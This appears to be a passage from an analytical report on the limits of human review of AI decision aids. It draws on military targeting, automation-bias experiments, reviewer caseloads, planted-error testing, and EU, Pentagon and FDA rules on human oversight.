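Investigators usually learn about failures of review because something terrible has happened, so these cases are weak evidence of how often review fails. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Outsiders don't know how many of those strikes hit the wrong target, how often reviewers removed a bad target, or how many warnings commanders bypassed without harm. In a famous success from 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an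 American missile launch was false, but his decision doesn't show that most officers would have done the same.

A feature that appears in every disaster may have nothing to do with the cause, because it may be just as common in successful reviews. If reviewers were rushed in nine out of ten failures and also in nine out of ten successful reviews, the failures provide no evidence that rushing made errors more likely. An experiment avoids this problem by giving the same cases to rushed and unrushed reviewers and comparing their errors, though it can't reproduce the fear of an incoming missile.

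Each case also had several causes, and fixing any one of them might have changed the outcome. The Tornado might have survived if its transponder had worked, if the battery had received its communications equipment, or if the software had used narrower criteria. Investigators can establish that each of these went wrong, but they can only estimate what would have happened if one had gone right. Case histories are better at showing that a failure is possible. A single case is enough to show that people choosing targets can miss a school when information is kept in separate databases.

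The people who supply the evidence may also have reasons to favour one explanation. Palantir benefits if the fault lies in the data, and officers benefit if it lies in the software or with their superiors. Anonymous sources are hard to check against one another, and several outlets may be repeating an account from the same few people. Much of the coverage of Minab relies on CNN's and Bloomberg's sources, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

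Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review for Minab that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still approving strikes on Iran could not learn from the interviews.

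## Staffing, training, testing and legal requirements

Even with a good display, reviewers need time to check, practice in catching errors, and an employer that finds out whether they do.

### Caps and rotation

A cap on cases per reviewer guarantees a minimum average time per case. US regulations for laboratories that screen cervical smears limit a technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Since 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has told laboratories to count a slide as half a slide if the technician looks only at areas that software has selected. That halves the minimum time, which is reasonable only if the software rarely overlooks abnormal cells.

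Unlike smears, emergency calls can't wait until the next day, so a workload cap in a fast-paced operation has to leave some capacity unused. If a review takes 90 seconds on average, a reviewer working without pause could handle 40 cases an hour. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, cases wait an average of six minutes for a reviewer when 32 arrive per hour and 13.5 minutes when 36 do. If two reviewers share a single queue of 64 cases an hour, each still handles an average of 32, but the average wait falls from six minutes to less than three.

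Rotating reviewers limits how long each one works without a break. European aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them, so an airport needs three screeners for every two machines in constant use. Other work may allow longer stretches, since the drone students' accuracy on the tanks stayed steady for about 45 minutes. Changing reviewers in the middle of a case risks losing what the first reviewer knew.

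### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one if they work independently. The reviewer in the earlier example of 100 outputs overrode six of the ten wrong outputs and nine of the 90 right ones. If either of two such reviewers can reject an output, they would stop 8.4 of the wrong outputs on average, but also reject about 17 of the right ones. Sending disagreements to a third person would avoid some of those needless rejections but take more time.

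Adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias in flight simulators. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce, and to follow its directives when other instruments contradicted them. A 2001 follow-up, *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that the problem persisted in crews of professional pilots.

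One likely reason is that the crew members were not independent, since both saw the same message from the aid. Each may also have left the checking to the other. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes this diffusion of responsibility and notes that people can also hand responsibility to a machine. If the second reviewer in the example copies the first, the pair still catches only six errors. An organisation that pays for a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has recorded their own, and give the second reviewer different evidence where it exists.

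### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person is overloaded and returns them when the load falls. The system can estimate workload from the number of waiting cases, the person's performance, or their heart and brain activity. Wilson and Russell (2007) found that people supervising simulated drones performed better when physiological signals triggered extra help than when the same help came at random.

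The choice of task to automate matters more for reviewers than the sensor that measures their workload. If software starts approving outputs whenever the queue grows, human checking stops when reviewers are least able to notice mistakes. Software that fills in forms or finds an ambulance would instead give reviewers more time to check. The system also needs a delay before it hands tasks back, because taking over a task lowers the measured workload and could make tasks switch back and forth between software and reviewers.

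Temporarily returning an automated task to people can also help them notice the automation's failures later. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, participants were poor at noticing the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than participants who had not taken over the monitoring. A dispatch centre could similarly have call takers assess some calls without software, though they would lose its help on those calls.

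### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared two ways of preparing 24 people to use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process. Some experienced the aid's failures during training, while others only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards.

The experiment was too small to settle whether this training prevents commission errors. If five of 12 warned trainees and one of 12 exposed trainees followed a wrong diagnosis, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from Manzey and colleagues' later experiment, in which students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another one.

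The benefit seems to depend on which failures people experience. In a separate study with 24 participants, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some participants with an aid that failed to raise alarms. These trainees later monitored more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors than those who had only received a warning. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any better, and they made as many commission errors. Training should therefore include both missed problems and wrong recommendations.

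Explaining automation bias to people is cheaper but less dependable. In the 2000 crew study, training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In the 2001 study of professional crews, neither such training nor on-screen prompts to verify made a difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice with an aid that always works may teach people not to check. The West Point comparison doesn't settle whether training helps, because it can't separate the effect of the cadets' training from that of their skill.

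Training reviewers on examples of AI errors can make them too suspicious of AI outputs. If one in five training outputs is wrong but only one in 200 is wrong at work, new reviewers may spend time on checks that aren't worthwhile. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling reviewers the real error rate.

### Making reviewers accountable

Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors on simulated flights when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

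Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. This may be because professionals assume that someone will judge their flying whatever the experimenter tells them. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

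Kupfer and colleagues tested a written notice of responsibility. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that supposedly rated applicants with AI. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. All participants received basic instructions. Some also read that the system could make errors and that they should check it. Others read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the system's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning.

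The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or on the choice of applicants. The error warning led people to open an average of 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, the warning significantly increased only their use of transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, and those transcripts could not reveal the dashboard's errors. People who received the warning did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

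The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Still, a warning is a poor safeguard if it increases confidence without improving decisions. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were held accountable for how they made decisions, but not when they were held accountable for the outcomes. Asking reviewers which evidence they checked may therefore work better than reminding them that they will be blamed for mistakes.

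### Planting errors

Kupfer and colleagues suggest putting errors into a decision aid and telling people when they miss one. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the weapon see a message that it was fictional, and those who miss it see a message that they missed it. The software also records the results, so the airport can measure the detection rate during ordinary shifts.

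Planted errors also make errors seem more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. If an aid makes five mistakes in 1,000 outputs and the organisation adds 20 more, the apparent error rate rises from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent. Reviewers may then reject more correct outputs as well as more errors, so the organisation should count both.

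A short test cannot measure one reviewer's detection rate precisely. If someone catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If 20 reviewers who all had a true rate of 80 per cent took the same test, two or three of them would probably score six or less by chance. Punishing them would be unfair, but pooling all 200 results would give a useful estimate for the team.

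The detection rate also helps estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers caught 12 real errors and normally catch 80 per cent, there were probably about 15, of which they missed three. The table shows how uncertain that estimate is:

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Real errors missed, if reviewers caught 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 0 to 15 |
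| 40 of 50 | 66–90% | 1 to 6 |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 2 to 5 |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% | 2 to 4 |

The ranges in the last column don't account for the role of chance in catching those 12, so the true uncertainty is greater. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If testers plant only obvious mistakes, or the planted errors look recognizably fake, the measured detection rate will be too high. Testers also can't plant types of errors that nobody has thought of.

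Airports can remove a fake gun from the screen immediately, but a false target in a live military system could lead to a real strike. Armed forces should therefore plant errors only in replays or exercises that are not connected to weapons. For example, an exercise could include a building with an outdated military label to test both Maven's new checks and the staff who respond to them.

### Europe's AI Act

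Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate checks matter, given how little a second crew member helped in the flight simulators.

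The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes software that prioritises emergency calls or patients, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The oversight duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

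Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum caseload. Kupfer and colleagues' warning made people more aware of possible errors without improving their choices, so an organisation could meet the awareness requirement and still have ineffective reviewers.

### The Pentagon's weapons directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012, and as of March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

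The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order is meant to speed up AI adoption while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Officials and experts disagree about what the 2023 directive requires. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But a War on the Rocks article by someone involved in the 2023 update calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop for each tactical use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the directive for not defining an "appropriate"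 level of judgement. A Senate bill that NOTUS described in June would apply the same phrase to planning attacks with AI, also without defining it.

The directive also does little to regulate brief human approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS proposes extending this definition to the software that chooses targets and directs weapons. The extended definition would still exclude software that needed a person's approval for every strike, even if the person spent only 20 seconds on each target.

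A more useful requirement may be that weapon systems are shown to perform adequately "under realistic conditions", as the Department of Defense summarises it. Testers could plant some wrong classifications, have operators work at wartime speed, and measure how many of the errors the operators stop.

### The FDA's test of independent review

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) deals with time pressure more directly. It explains which software for health professionals counts as a medical device and so comes under the agency's oversight. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but the law it interprets exempts software only if it meets four criteria. One excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings. Another requires software to be intended to let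 professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion on independent review by explaining in plain language what data the software needs, how they built it and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that fails the criterion is not banned. The FDA does intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours, for example, but not for certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of them.

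The guidance says automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information. The experiments on time pressure only partly support this, but the FDA's rule doesn't depend on it, because a doctor without enough time can't fully review a recommendation even if they aren't biased. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. One way to decide would be to compare the time a check takes with the time available.

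Another weakness is that the criterion is based on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. Software could pass because a doctor has the time and information to review its advice, even if most doctors accept it without review. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their design meets the criterion, and those tests could include wrong recommendations.

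### Requiring proof that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume abilities people don't have. He cited evidence that people often fail to judge the quality of algorithmic advice or correct its errors. He also argued that oversight rules can do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame.

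One reply is that the law could require measured performance, not just the presence of a reviewer. Green's own proposal is similar. It would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. The experiments also suggest that people can get better at overseeing AI when they experience failures and when checking is easier.

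A regulator might require reviewers to stop at least 80 per cent of serious errors at their normal caseload, while rejecting no more than 5 per cent of correct outputs. Showing that a team meets the 80 per cent requirement would take a test with many planted errors. If the team caught all of ten, the result would show only that its detection rate was probably above 69 per cent. Catching 90 of 100 would put the lower limit at 82 per cent. An outside body should choose the errors, because an agency testing itself could pick easy ones.

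If a team fails, the organisation could reduce its caseload, retrain it or improve the display, then test the team again with new errors. If the team still fails, the organisation should not count human review as a safeguard when deciding whether the aid is safe to use.
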